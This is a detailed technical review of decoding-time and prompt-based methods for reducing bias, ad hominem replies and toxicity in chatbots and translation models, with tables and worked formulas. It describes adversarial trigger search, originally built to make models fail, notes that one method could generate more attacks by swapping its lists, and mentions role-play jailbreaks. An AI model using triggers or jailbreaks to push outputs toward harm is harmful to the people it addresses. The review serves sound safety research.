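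SalienSimTop-k doesn't require retraining the chatbot, but it does require a labelled corpus for each kind of harm. Sheng and colleagues suggest that it would also work for microaggressions, but they tested it only on ad hominems, in English and with one chatbot. They also acknowledge that someone could use the technique to produce more attacks, which would only require swapping the two lists.

### A test against triggers, PPLM and further training

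This experiment is one of the few that compare all three families of constrained decoding. The adversarial trigger was a nonsense string ("Franç casterbecca Unsure filler willpower") placed before each post. The distribution rectification method was PPLM, which changes the model's internal activations as it generates text. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of DialoGPT on human replies about working from home, which contained few attacks, and tested this copy with and without SalienSimTop-k.

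To count attacks at scale, they trained a classifier on the labelled pairs. It takes both the post and the reply as input, because "those who promote veganism are arrogant fools" is a personal attack on someone who has just promoted veganism, but not on someone who says they don't understand it. On 320 test pairs, half of them attacks, its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 80%. Workers also judged 100 replies for each method and topic.

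In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of replies to all posts on the topic that the classifier flagged, and the second is the percentage that people labelled as attacks.

| Method | Black Lives Matter | MeToo | Veganism | Working from home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DialoGPT | 21.7 / 16 | 18.5 / 10 | 12.0 / 4 | 7.1 / 1 |
| Trigger | 12.6 / 9 | 10.5 / 8 | 6.6 / 4 | 3.9 / 1 |
| PPLM | 11.1 / 5 | 8.0 / 2 | 5.1 / 0 | 3.0 / 1 |
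| Further training | 11.0 / 11 | 8.9 / 8 | 4.0 / 2 | 1.9 / 3 |
| SalienSimTop-k | 6.7 / 5 | 5.7 / 1 | 2.9 / 2 | 2.0 / 1 |
| Further training + SalienSimTop-k | 3.6 / 4 | 2.6 / 4 | 0.9 / 3 | 0.2 / 1 |

Sheng and colleagues conclude that SalienSimTop-k was the most effective single method and that further training could improve it. The classifier's figures support this, but the human labels don't. Out of 400 replies per method, people found 31 attacks from plain DialoGPT, 22 with the trigger, 24 after further training, 9 with SalienSimTop-k, 8 with PPLM and 12 with SalienSimTop-k and further training combined. The drop from 31 to 8 or 9 is too large to be due to chance, but the drop to 22 could be, and so could the differences between PPLM, SalienSimTop-k and the combination.

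One possible reason for the disagreement is that the phrase lists and the classifier came from the same labelled replies. If the classifier relies heavily on phrases such as "you're a", avoiding those phrases will lower its scores more than it lowers the number of attacks. The researchers also used the labelled data to find the trigger and train PPLM's classifier, so those methods may benefit too, though perhaps less directly.

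By the classifier's count, attacks also remained unevenly spread. SalienSimTop-k narrowed the gap in attack rates between posts about Black Lives Matter and posts about working from home from 14.6 percentage points to 4.7. But the rate for Black Lives Matter posts was still more than three times the rate for working-from-home posts, as it had been with plain DialoGPT.

Workers then rated each reply's relevance to the post and its coherence on scales from 1 to 5. Each cell shows relevance, then coherence.

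| Method | Black Lives Matter | MeToo | Veganism | Working from home | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DialoGPT | 3.0 / 4.5 | 3.5 / 4.3 | 3.2 / 4.2 | 2.6 / 4.3 | 3.1 / 4.3 |
| Trigger | 3.0 / 4.5 | 3.2 / 4.5 | 2.8 / 4.3 | 2.8 / 4.4 | 3.0 / 4.4 |
| PPLM | 3.0 / 4.1 | 3.0 / 3.7 | 2.9 / 3.6 | 2.6 / 3.8 | 2.9 / 3.8 |
| Further training | 3.6 / 4.2 | 3.6 / 4.1 | 3.4 / 3.6 | 3.7 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 4.0 |
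| SalienSimTop-k | 3.2 / 4.5 | 3.2 / 4.4 | 3.6 / 4.1 | 3.1 / 4.4 | 3.3 / 4.4 |
| Further training + SalienSimTop-k | 3.1 / 3.8 | 3.6 / 3.8 | 3.2 / 3.9 | 4.1 / 4.1 | 3.5 / 3.9 |

Sheng and colleagues report an average relevance of 4.1 for SalienSimTop-k, the highest of any method. But its scores for the four topics average 3.3, so the 4.1 is probably a misprint. With 3.3 instead, further training gives the most relevant replies. SalienSimTop-k still does at least as well as plain DialoGPT on average relevance and coherence, while PPLM scores half a point lower than DialoGPT on coherence. Small differences mean little, because each topic score comes from only 25 replies and the raters agreed only moderately.

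SalienSimTop-k was also fast. Only 13% of its operations were retries or steps back, and it produced a reply in less than a second, about as quickly as plain DialoGPT. PPLM was slower because it needs many iterations for each token. Finding the trigger took one to two hours.

Further training helps only if the data are suitable. When the researchers trained DialoGPT on human replies about Black Lives Matter, the share of attacks in its own replies on that topic rose from 21.7% to 27.5%.

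### Choosing the right gender in translation

SalienSimTop-k intervenes during generation. *First the Worst* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2021) instead lets a translation model finish several candidates and then chooses among them. The English word "doctor" has no gender, but Spanish requires a choice between "el médico" and "la médica". Translation models often use the stereotypical form even when a "he" or "she" elsewhere in the sentence indicates the doctor's gender. Ordinary beam search helps little because its candidates tend to differ in synonyms and tenses but keep the same gender.

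The researchers therefore ran beam search twice with the same model. The first pass produced an ordinary translation. A program then listed the masculine and feminine forms of each gendered word in it, and the second pass could choose only between these forms. For "el médico" there are four combinations, two of which are ungrammatical ("la médico" and "el médica"). The second pass produced a list of candidates that differed mainly in gender.

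To choose from the list, the software finds the English pronoun and the person it refers to, and finds the words for that person in each translation. A translation gets one point for every one of these words whose gender matches the pronoun. The software picks the translation with the most points and, if there is a tie, the tied translation with the highest probability under the model.

One test sentence was "The broker called the client because she had new stocks to recommend." All four candidates from ordinary beam search translated "the broker" into German as the masculine "der Makler". With the constraint, the third of the four candidates used the feminine "die Maklerin". It was less probable than the first two, but the method chose it because its gender matched "she". The method can't help if the right form isn't among the candidates. For "The teacher explained the situation to the chief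 and felt understood by her", no candidate used a feminine form for "the chief", with or without the constraint.

Saunders and colleagues measured accuracy on WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences in which a pronoun reveals the gender of someone with a given occupation. The table shows how often the translation gave the occupation the right gender. The reranking rows use WinoMT's labels for who the pronoun refers to, except the last row, which uses a language model's predictions.

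| Method | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search, 4 beams | 60.1% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Constraint only, 4 beams | 59.1% | 48.3% | 47.4% |
| Reranking only, 4 beams | 66.5% | 53.9% | 52.0% |
| Both, 4 beams | 77.9% | 55.7% | 54.5% |
| Both, 20 beams | 84.2% | 66.3% | 65.3% |
| Both, 20 beams, no labels | 81.8% | 63.5% | 62.8% |

The constraint has almost no effect on its own, because the model still ranks its original choice of gender first. It becomes useful when the software reranks the candidates by gender. More beams help, but the gains are small beyond about twelve.

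The full method hardly changed general translation quality compared with ordinary beam search. BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 42.7 to 42.6 in German, rose from 27.5 to 27.8 in Spanish and stayed at 23.8 in Hebrew. These scores came from ordinary test texts, where gender seldom matters.

The method also compared well with retraining. Saunders and colleagues tuned a second model on sentences about occupations and used it to rescore gendered versions of the original translations. With 20 beams, this gave an accuracy of 79.6% in German, 62.1% in Spanish and 52.8% in Hebrew, below the figures in the last row of the table. Reranking the tuned model's own candidates raised accuracy to 83.6%, 73.9% and 62.9%.

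The same rule can handle people who use neither "he" nor "she". For each of 1,826 sentences with "they", the researchers added to the candidates one translation with placeholders for new gender-neutral forms. The rule picked that translation 92% of the time. This tests only the choice among candidates, since the model didn't produce the neutral translation itself.

Choosing candidates by general quality doesn't have the same effect. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) used TowerInstruct, a translation model, to generate 50 candidates for sentences that leave a person's gender open, then selected the one with the highest automatic quality score. The balance between feminine and masculine forms, where 0 is even and negative values mean more masculine ones, was −45.67 with greedy search, compared with −46.84 using one quality score and −43.47 using another. The translations therefore remained heavily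 masculine. *When is more search useful?* (2026) notes that selection can inherit biases from quality scores, but leaves the interaction between search and bias to future work.

The original problem also persists in newer models, at least small ones. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, tested the 7-billion-parameter TowerInstruct on WinoMT from English to Italian. It got the gender right for 72.9% of the men but only 52.0% of the women. It translated both sentences correctly in 36.7% of the pairs that differed only in "he" or "she".

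*Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026) describes a more flexible reranker, which chooses among five candidates with a weighted sum:

$$S(y)=0.35\,Q(y)+1.0\,G(x,y)-0.35\,E(y)$$

$Q$ is a rough estimate of quality based on features such as length and repetition, $G$ rewards a translation $y$ that preserves the gender cue in the English sentence $x$, and $E$ penalizes Hindi constructions that hide gender. Saunders and colleagues rank candidates by gender first and use probability only to break ties, so a clumsy translation with one more matching word always ranks above a better one. With a weighted sum, a large enough difference in quality can outweigh a small difference in gender scores.

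## Searching for a trigger that evens out bias

One method in the ad hominem experiment was a trigger, a nonsense string that the software put before every post. *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020) explains how to search for a string that makes a model write about two demographic groups with more equal regard. Researchers first devised this kind of search to make models fail, but it works for any goal that can be written as a formula.

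The search takes place once, before anyone uses the model. The software then puts the trigger in front of every prompt, hidden from the user, and the model generates text as usual. This adds little computation. With a 10-token prompt and a 20-token continuation, a six-token trigger raises the number of token positions to process from 29 to 35. Since every prompt starts with the same six tokens, the software could also compute their keys and values once and reuse them.

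When the researchers asked DialoGPT what Shanice, a popular Black name, was known for, it generated the reply "Fighting people?" For Molly, a popular White name, the reply described a great writer and comedian. When the researchers put the trigger "MITkjRole Advent agile pace" before the question, the replies described Shanice as a professor and Molly as a former administrator at a consulting firm. The researchers hand-picked the two replies generated without the trigger, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

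### The mitigation objective

The search needs prompts and target sentences. Each prompt combines a group with a template from the 2019 regard study, as in "The man was described as" and "The woman was described as". The targets are the 302 sentences that people labelled for that study, of which 117 have negative regard, 93 neutral and 92 positive. For example, "a terrible person" would be a negative target and "a great person" a positive one.

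For a trigger $t$, the search measures how readily the model would continue the prompts about group $d$ with the targets that have regard $r$:

$$F(Y_r;t,X_d)=\sum_{(x,y)\in(X_d,Y_r)}\;\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log P(y_i\mid t,x,y_{1:i-1})$$

Here $X_d$ is the set of prompts about the group, $Y_r$ is the set of targets, and $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of a target. The inner sum is the log-probability of one whole target sentence given the trigger and the prompt. At this stage the model only assigns probabilities to existing sentences and doesn't generate any text.

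The mitigation objective combines six of these terms. With $d_1$ for the man and $d_2$ for the woman, the search looks for the trigger that maximizes

$$\begin{aligned}&\alpha\,[F(Y_{neu};t,X_{d_1})+F(Y_{pos};t,X_{d_1})+F(Y_{neu};t,X_{d_2})+F(Y_{pos};t,X_{d_2})]\\&-\beta\,[F(Y_{neg};t,X_{d_1})+F(Y_{neg};t,X_{d_2})]\end{aligned}$$

The first bracket rewards a trigger that makes neutral and positive sentences more probable for both groups, and the second penalizes one that makes negative sentences more probable for either. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two, and the researchers got the best results with both set to 1.

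Suppose there were only one target of each kind, and a new trigger changed the log-probabilities as follows:

| Prompt | Target | Sign in the objective | Old trigger | New trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man was described as | a tall person | + | −9.0 | −8.5 |
| The man was described as | a great person | + | −8.0 | −7.0 |
| The man was described as | a terrible person | − | −7.0 | −8.0 |
| The woman was described as | a tall person | + | −9.0 | −8.8 |
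| The woman was described as | a great person | + | −7.5 | −7.0 |
| The woman was described as | a terrible person | − | −8.0 | −8.5 |

The objective rises from −18.5 to −14.8, so the search would rank the new trigger higher. The man's prompts contribute 2.5 of the 3.7 gain, and the woman's contribute 1.2.

The formula doesn't compare the two groups. A trigger that gained 3.7 for the man and nothing for the woman would score just as well. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this and treat reducing negative text about everyone as a way to narrow the gap. This has some logic, because if fewer than 10% of the texts about each group are negative, the difference can't exceed 10 percentage points. But within that limit the gap could widen even as the objective improves, so only an experiment can show whether a trigger makes treatment more equal.

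### Replacing one token at a time

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10²⁸ possible strings of six tokens, far too many to test. The search therefore changes one token at a time and uses gradients to guess which changes are worth trying. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, describe this step in detail for a variant that finds prompts for tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. Applied to bias, the procedure is roughly this:

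1. Start with a default string, "the the the the the the".
2. Put it before a batch of prompts and targets, run the model, and compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the embedding of the first trigger token. The gradient shows in which direction a small change to that embedding would raise the objective fastest.
3. Use the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would improve the objective in that position, and keep the $k$ tokens with the best estimates.
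4. Run the model with each of these candidates and keep the one that actually gives the highest value.
5. Do the same for the next position, and return to the first after the last. Stop when no replacement improves the objective.

The estimate in the third step is

$$\Delta_w\approx(e_w-e_{\text{now}})\cdot g$$

where $e_w$ is the embedding of the candidate token, $e_{\text{now}}$ is the embedding of the current one and $g$ is the gradient. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, the current token were at (0.1, 0.2) and the gradient were (2, −1). A candidate at (0.4, 0.1) would have an estimated gain of 0.3 × 2 + (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.7. One at (0, 0.5) would have an estimated loss of 0.5.

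The estimate is inexact because the objective doesn't change linearly between the two embeddings, so each candidate still has to be run through the model. Finding the candidates takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass, and testing them takes $k$ more forward passes. Shin and colleagues tried values of $k$ between 10 and 100. Testing the whole vocabulary would take 50,000 forward passes for each position.

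The search stops when no single-token replacement can improve the string, but a better string that differs in two tokens may well exist. *Triggering Models* (Kraft, 2021), a master's thesis, applied the method to German with the original code. Kraft ran the search three times, with the data in a different order each time, and the three resulting triggers had no word in common.

The triggers look like nonsense because the objective doesn't measure readability and many GPT-2 tokens are fragments of words. The trigger for men and women was "NAS WATCHEDBuyableInstoreAndOnline KDE kindsonian". The researchers excluded tokens with digits or punctuation after noticing that triggers with parentheses, for example, led to worse text. They also tried starting from random tokens and working from right to left, but the row of "the"s and the left-to-right order worked best.

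### Results with GPT-2

The researchers searched for three triggers for the smallest GPT-2, one for each pair of groups: men and women, Black and White people, and gay and straight people. They generated 1,000 texts about each group with and without the trigger and labelled them with a regard classifier. The classifier takes the majority vote of three models and was 80% accurate on test sentences. In all three pairs, the gap in negative regard between the two groups was smaller with the trigger.

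To reduce noise, the researchers used only the five templates about respect in this evaluation, although the search had also used the five about occupation. The test therefore leaves out the occupation prompts, for which GPT-2's output had been less favorable to women than to men in the 2019 study.

The classifier also comes from the same project as the target sentences, so a trigger could raise scores by favouring phrases the classifier has learned to recognize as positive. To check for this, the researchers had three people label the regard of 100 texts for each group and condition. Their labels fell in similar proportions to the classifier's. The average human and automatic scores for each group under each condition had a Spearman correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean that both ranked the averages in the same order.

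That figure compares averages, so we can't infer much from it about single texts. People agreed with 69% of the classifier's negative labels, and the classifier found 87% of the texts that people labelled negative. It must therefore have labelled about a quarter more texts negative than people did (0.87/0.69 ≈ 1.26). It also found only 65% of the texts that people labelled positive. GPT-2's output was thus somewhat less negative than the automatic scores indicate, but if the errors are similar for both groups, they shouldn't affect the gap much.

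People also rated the grammar of 50 texts for each group and condition on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Group in the prompt | No trigger | Mitigation trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Woman | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Black person | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| White person | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Gay person | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Straight person | 4.9 | 4.9 |

A nonsensical string before the prompt evidently doesn't make the output ungrammatical. But under the raters' instructions, a text didn't have to make sense, and "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was an example of a perfect 5, so the ratings don't measure coherence or relevance. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021) warned in their survey *Societal Biases in Language Generation* that control during generation can push a model into degenerate text, and recommended testing coherence, fluency and relevance to the task.

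### Results with names in DialoGPT

People rarely ask a chatbot about "the Black person", so the DialoGPT experiment used 80 first names, divided equally between popular Black and White names and between female and male ones. The templates became questions, such as "What was Molly known for?" The search used 16 of the 40 names in each group, leaving 24 to test whether the trigger also worked for names outside the search.

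The table shows average regard, with negative replies counting as −1, neutral ones as 0 and positive ones as 1. The researchers searched for separate triggers for race and gender.

| Names | Black, no trigger | White, no trigger | Black, trigger | White, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Used in the search | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Not used in the search | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

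| Names | Female, no trigger | Male, no trigger | Female, trigger | Male, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Used in the search | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Not used in the search | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The racial gap fell from 0.07 to 0.01 for the 16 names used in the search and from 0.08 to 0.02 for names not used in it, so the trigger's effect was not limited to the original names. Triggers found with names from only one group could also help the other groups, but searching with a mixture of names worked better.

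It is less clear how strong the evidence for the original gap was. The researchers tested it by splitting the names at random into two sets 100 times and measuring the gap each time. These gaps averaged 0, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A gap of 0.07 is therefore about 2.3 standard deviations from 0, and one at least that large would occur by chance about once in 50 splits. But the paper reports 22.7 standard deviations for this gap, and 12.2 for the gender gap of 0.04.

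Both figures are about ten times too large, probably because the researchers divided the standard deviation by 10, the square root of the number of random splits. That would be a mistake, because anyone could then make a result more significant by shuffling the names more often. Without that division, the gender gap is only 1.3 standard deviations from 0 and could easily be due to chance.

The trigger clearly made DialoGPT more complimentary about both groups. Over thousands of replies, average regard rose by 0.23 for Black names and 0.15 for White names. The trigger plausibly also made the chatbot fairer, but the evidence for that is weaker, because the racial gap shrank by 0.06, only about twice the standard deviation of the random gaps.

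### Triggers change the subject

The trigger in the Shanice example begins with "MIT", which led the model to describe her as a professor at MIT. Similarly, GPT-2's trigger for Black and White people contained "Leica", a camera brand, and "natureconservancy", and the most frequent words in the resulting texts included many about photography and nature for both groups. One text described a Black person as known for "their love of nature".

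Kraft observed the same thing in German. One trigger contained "Kaufmann" (merchant), and the model gave people more jobs in sales. Another trigger shifted the jobs towards medicine. Readable triggers can have this effect too. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021), putting "Muslims are luxurious" before a prompt made violent completions less common, but many of the new completions were about money, including one in which two men in a bar each ordered $200,000 worth of whisky.

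Triggers may work partly by changing the subject. A text about nature photography offers few occasions to call someone a criminal, whichever group the person belongs to. If so, a trigger would help less when the prompt already fixes the subject, as a question about a court case does. The experiments can't settle this, because prompts such as "The man was known for" leave the subject almost open. A trigger that makes a chatbot more likely to invent professorships would also be a serious drawback if the chatbot has to give correct information about real people.

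### Stereotypes that count as positive

The objective penalizes only negative regard, so optimizing it need not remove flattering stereotypes. Kraft used word lists to check for them. Without a trigger, 12.6% of the German model's sentences about women mentioned caring for others or for a family, compared with 4.3% of those about men. Most of these sentences had neutral or positive regard. The trigger removed the negative stereotypes Kraft had measured, such as sexualized descriptions of women and descriptions of men as criminals, but women were still more likely to be described as caregivers.

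The English experiment shows a slight sign of the same problem. In one of the texts GPT-2 wrote with the trigger for men and women, the woman was known for "her work on the kitchen". The phrase isn't negative, so the objective wouldn't penalize it and the regard classifier wouldn't flag it.

It is also unclear how far a trigger's benefits extend beyond the prompts and groups used to find it. Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023) report in *Nationality Bias in Text Generation* that triggers reduced GPT-2's bias against countries with few internet users, so the method works for other kinds of groups. But when Esiobu and colleagues tested a trigger on a larger GPT-2, negative regard fell from 25.1% to 18.2% on the regard templates, while toxicity rose from 11.9% to 17.2% on another set of prompts. Sheng and colleagues noted in a 2021 survey that nobody had thoroughly studied whether reducing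 bias for one characteristic, such as gender, makes it worse for another, such as race.

### The price of searching for tokens

For these small models, a search took one to two hours on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 56 times as much computation per token as the smallest GPT-2, so the same search would take two to five days on that card, and the model would have to be compressed to fit in its memory. Newer hardware is much faster, but one search is seldom enough. Sheng and colleagues tried every combination of 0, 1 and 2 for the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and each pair of groups needed its own trigger. A set of trial runs for Shin and colleagues' related method took two days on eight cards of the same type.

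Adapting the search to another language can also take manual work. In English, the researchers could insert "the man" or "the woman" into the same target sentence. German nouns and pronouns change with the person's gender, so Kraft had to prepare separate versions of many sentences, for example with "Leiter" for a male manager and "Leiterin" for a female one.

The search also needs gradients, which only someone with access to the model's weights can compute. But the resulting trigger is ordinary text, so it can be added to any model's prompt. Kraft put a trigger found with the German GPT-2 before prompts for GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI has not released. GPT-3 then wrote fewer negative sentences, and fewer that matched the lists of sexist themes. But even without the trigger, regard hadn't differed significantly between its sentences about men and those about women, so this test could hardly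 show a narrower gap.

Because tokens are discrete, a developer can't adjust a trigger slightly. With vocabulary shift, a developer can lower the strength $\beta$ from 3 to 2.9, but a trigger changes only when one token replaces another, and even a single replacement can alter both the subject and the balance between groups. Sheng and colleagues suggest this is one reason the mix of negative, neutral and positive texts varied so much from one pair of groups to another. Later methods avoid the problem by learning vectors that don't have to correspond to any token.

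## Learned prefixes and optimised prompts in place of searched triggers

A trigger search can only move from one token to another. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the current token was at (0.1, 0.2) and the gradient was (2, −1), but there may be no other token a short distance from there along the gradient.

A vector that doesn't have to belong to a token can move freely. With a step size of 0.01, one step takes it to (0.12, 0.19). The gradient is reliable over such a short distance, and the vectors at all positions can move at once. Developers train language models the same way, except that here the model's weights stay frozen and only the vectors change.

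The drawback of learned prefixes is that they are vectors, not text, so they work only if whoever runs the model can insert them. Kraft could paste a trigger from a German GPT-2 into GPT-3's prompt because the trigger was text.

### Training opposed prefixes together

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, trained two sets of vectors, called prefixes, for GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. One prefix makes toxic text more likely and the other makes non-toxic text more likely. Each prefix adds ten positions to the model's cache, with trained keys and values in each of the 24 layers instead of ones computed from tokens. Each prefix contains about 490,000 numbers, or 0.14% of the model's parameter count.

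The training data were comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. For a comment $x$ with label $y$, training minimizes $0.8\,L_{LM}+0.2\,L_d$, where

$$L_{LM}=-\sum_t\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},y),\qquad L_d=-\log\frac{p(x\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')}$$

and $p(x\mid y)$ is the probability the model gives the comment with prefix $y$ in place. The first term rewards each prefix for making comments of its own kind probable. The second compares the two prefixes on the same comment.

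Suppose a toxic comment has a log-probability of −60 with the toxic prefix and −61 with the non-toxic one, which gives an $L_d$ of 0.31. If training lowers the log-probability with the non-toxic prefix to −64, $L_d$ falls to 0.02, while $L_{LM}$ stays at 60 because it doesn't depend on that prefix. $L_d$ therefore uses toxic comments to train the non-toxic prefix to make such text less likely.

Qian and colleagues tested the methods on 203 non-toxic prompts from the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, generating 20 continuations of each. They report toxicity as a percentage without defining it further. GeDi, one of the methods they compared, uses a second language model to reweight the next-token distribution.

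| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 Medium | 57.4% | 37.2 |
| "This is a non-toxic comment:" before the prompt | 62.3% | 39.0 |
| Prefix trained without $L_d$ | 51.7% | 78.7 |
| Contrastive prefix | 21.7% | 85.3 |
| Contrastive prefix, 24 comments per label | 18.8% | 95.3 |
| PPLM | 30.0% | 148.5 |
| GeDi | 20.5% | 166.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from $L_d$. But perplexity more than doubles, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of high linguistic quality. That claim fits the sentiment experiment better, where perplexity rose only from 13.6 to about 14. Human raters judged text from the sentiment and topic experiments but not the detoxified text, so it is unclear how much worse the detoxified text reads.

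The prefix trained on 24 comments per label had lower toxicity than the one trained on the full dataset, but higher perplexity. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so the difference may be noise. Qian and colleagues also trained prefixes without any labels, using a second GPT-2 to predict which prefix suits each comment. Toxicity fell to 17.6% and perplexity rose to 100. Someone had to check by hand which prefix was the toxic one.

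*LiFi* (2024) describes prefix methods as efficient but weak at control. This was true in the sentiment experiment, where a classifier judged 97% of GeDi's texts negative when that was the goal, compared with 80% of the prefix's. The two did about equally well on toxicity, and the prefix had half GeDi's perplexity. The prefix took 0.64 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.96 for GeDi, 11.2 for PPLM and a baseline of 0.51 for plain GPT-2.

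### Subtracting an adversarial prompt

*Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Opposite Prompt Optimization, which uses a harmful prompt at every step of generation, whereas a toxic prefix is not used after training. It addresses a different kind of harm, chatbots that comply with harmful requests such as writing a threatening letter.

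The method learns two soft prompts, sequences of vectors used in place of word embeddings at the model's input. The safeguarding prompt starts as a handwritten instruction to be safe and respectful, and the adversarial prompt starts as its opposite. ChatGPT supplied 100 harmless and 100 harmful instructions. A Llama 2 model without safety training answered each one three times, once with the handwritten safe instruction, once with its opposite and once with neither, which gave 600 answers. ChatGPT then labelled each answer as a refusal or not.

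The safeguarding prompt minimizes

$$L_{SP}=-\mathbb{E}_{HR}[\log P(y_t)]-\mathbb{E}_{HA}[\log(1-P(y_t))]-\mathbb{E}_{S}[\log P(y_t)]$$

where $P(y_t)$ is the probability of the next token of an answer, given the soft prompt, the instruction and the answer so far. The first term makes refusals of harmful instructions ($HR$) more likely, the second makes compliance with them ($HA$) less likely, and the third preserves the answers to harmless instructions ($S$). For the adversarial prompt, $HR$ and $HA$ change places.

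According to the longer first version of the paper, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, this takes less than three minutes per model on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. When a user sends a request, the model processes it once with each soft prompt and combines the logits:

$$u=u_S-\alpha\,u_A$$

Suppose that after a request for a threatening letter, the safeguarding prompt gives "Sorry" a logit of 4 and "Dear" a logit of 5, while the adversarial prompt gives them 1 and 6. Subtracting $\alpha$ times the adversarial logits from the safeguarding ones turns a trigger method into distribution rectification. With $\alpha=0.5$, the value used in the experiments, "Sorry" gets 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 and "Dear" gets 5 − 3 = 2. The model now starts with "Sorry", although the safeguarding prompt alone would have made it start with "Dear".

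Where the two prompts agree, the formula halves every logit, which is the same as raising the temperature from 1 to 2. This made no difference in the experiments because they always took the most probable token. With random sampling, it would make ordinary text noticeably more erratic unless a developer lowered the temperature.

*Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (2024) contrasts two separate models of the same size, using probabilities instead of logits. This raised perplexity by 21% for the smallest GPT-2 but by 9% for the largest. Zhang and colleagues didn't report perplexity.

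They tested seven models on 100 harmful requests from each of five collections and had ChatGPT judge whether the answers were harmless. They mainly compared their method with Instructive Decoding, which also subtracts logits but takes them from a run with either no system prompt or a handwritten harmful one.

| Model | Handwritten safe prompt | Instructive Decoding, no prompt | Instructive Decoding, harmful prompt | Learned prompts |
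|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, uncensored | 50.4% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 92.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 72.0% | 91.2% | 85.6% | 98.6% |
| Bloom 7B | 41.6% | 60.2% | 56.2% | 75.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 72.6% | 81.4% | 83.0% | 92.2% |
| Guanaco 13B | 78.6% | 85.2% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.2% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 92.4% | 95.8% | 96.0% | 97.2% |

The gains are large for models with little safety training and small for the others. Two chat models that Meta had trained on human feedback already gave harmless answers to at least 98% of requests, so they could hardly improve on these tests. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, left more room for improvement. Zhao and colleagues found that a role-play jailbreak reduced Mistral's share of harmless answers to 21%, and the learned prompts raised it to 75%.

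Both soft prompts contribute, but the safeguarding prompt matters more. With the uncensored Llama 2, replacing the adversarial prompt with no prompt lowered the share of harmless outputs from 96% to 92% on one collection and from 95% to 68% on another. Doing the same with the safeguarding prompt lowered it to 18% and 15%.

A model that refused everything would score 100% on this measure, so the effect on ordinary requests matters too. ChatGPT compared each model's answers to 100 general instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The share of the model's answers that ChatGPT preferred stayed at 83% for Llama 2 and rose from 88% to 89% for Llama 3. It fell from 92% to 85% for Guanaco 7B, though with so few instructions that could be chance.

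### Adjusting the prompt at every request

Both of these methods need gradients during training. TIDE, introduced in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), works without them. It starts afresh with every prompt and adjusts the prompt's embeddings until the continuation scores as non-toxic.

Let $X$ be the embeddings of the prompt and $\Phi(X)$ the toxicity of the text the model writes from them. TIDE works as follows:

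1. Generate a continuation from $X$ and score it.
2. Add a different random disturbance $\mu U_i$ to the embeddings $N$ times, and generate and score a continuation each time.
3. Estimate the gradient from the changes in the score:

$$g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

4. Move $X$ a fixed distance in the direction opposite to $g$. If this takes it too far from the original prompt, as measured by cosine similarity, pull it back to the limit.
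5. Stop if the new continuation scores below 0.5. Otherwise repeat, up to ten times.

Suppose the first continuation scores 0.8 and two disturbances with $\mu=0.1$ give scores of 0.7 and 0.85. Their weights in the sum are −1 and 0.5. The prompt therefore moves towards the first disturbance and half as strongly away from the second.

Saglam and Kalogerias describe this direction as near-optimal, but their argument assumes that toxicity changes smoothly with the embeddings, which they acknowledge they can't verify. At the low temperature they used, the toxicity score probably jumps when one word replaces another. Still, 8 or 16 perturbations were enough in practice. The shifts were small enough that converting the adjusted vectors back to tokens recovered the original prompt every time. TIDE therefore uses embeddings that lie between those of actual tokens, which a trigger search can't reach.

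The TIDE evaluation used four models and 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with three continuations per prompt at temperature 0.1. RAD, the strongest competitor, reweights tokens with a trained reward model, at an adjustable strength. The table reports RAD at the strength that brought its perplexity closest to TIDE's. Each cell shows average maximum toxicity, toxicity probability and perplexity.

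| Model | Plain | RAD | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.591 / 63.9% / 4.13 | 0.209 / 12.0% / 5.50 | 0.156 / 0.3% / 5.53 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.547 / 58.8% / 3.36 | 0.206 / 12.1% / 4.31 | 0.151 / 0.2% / 4.57 |
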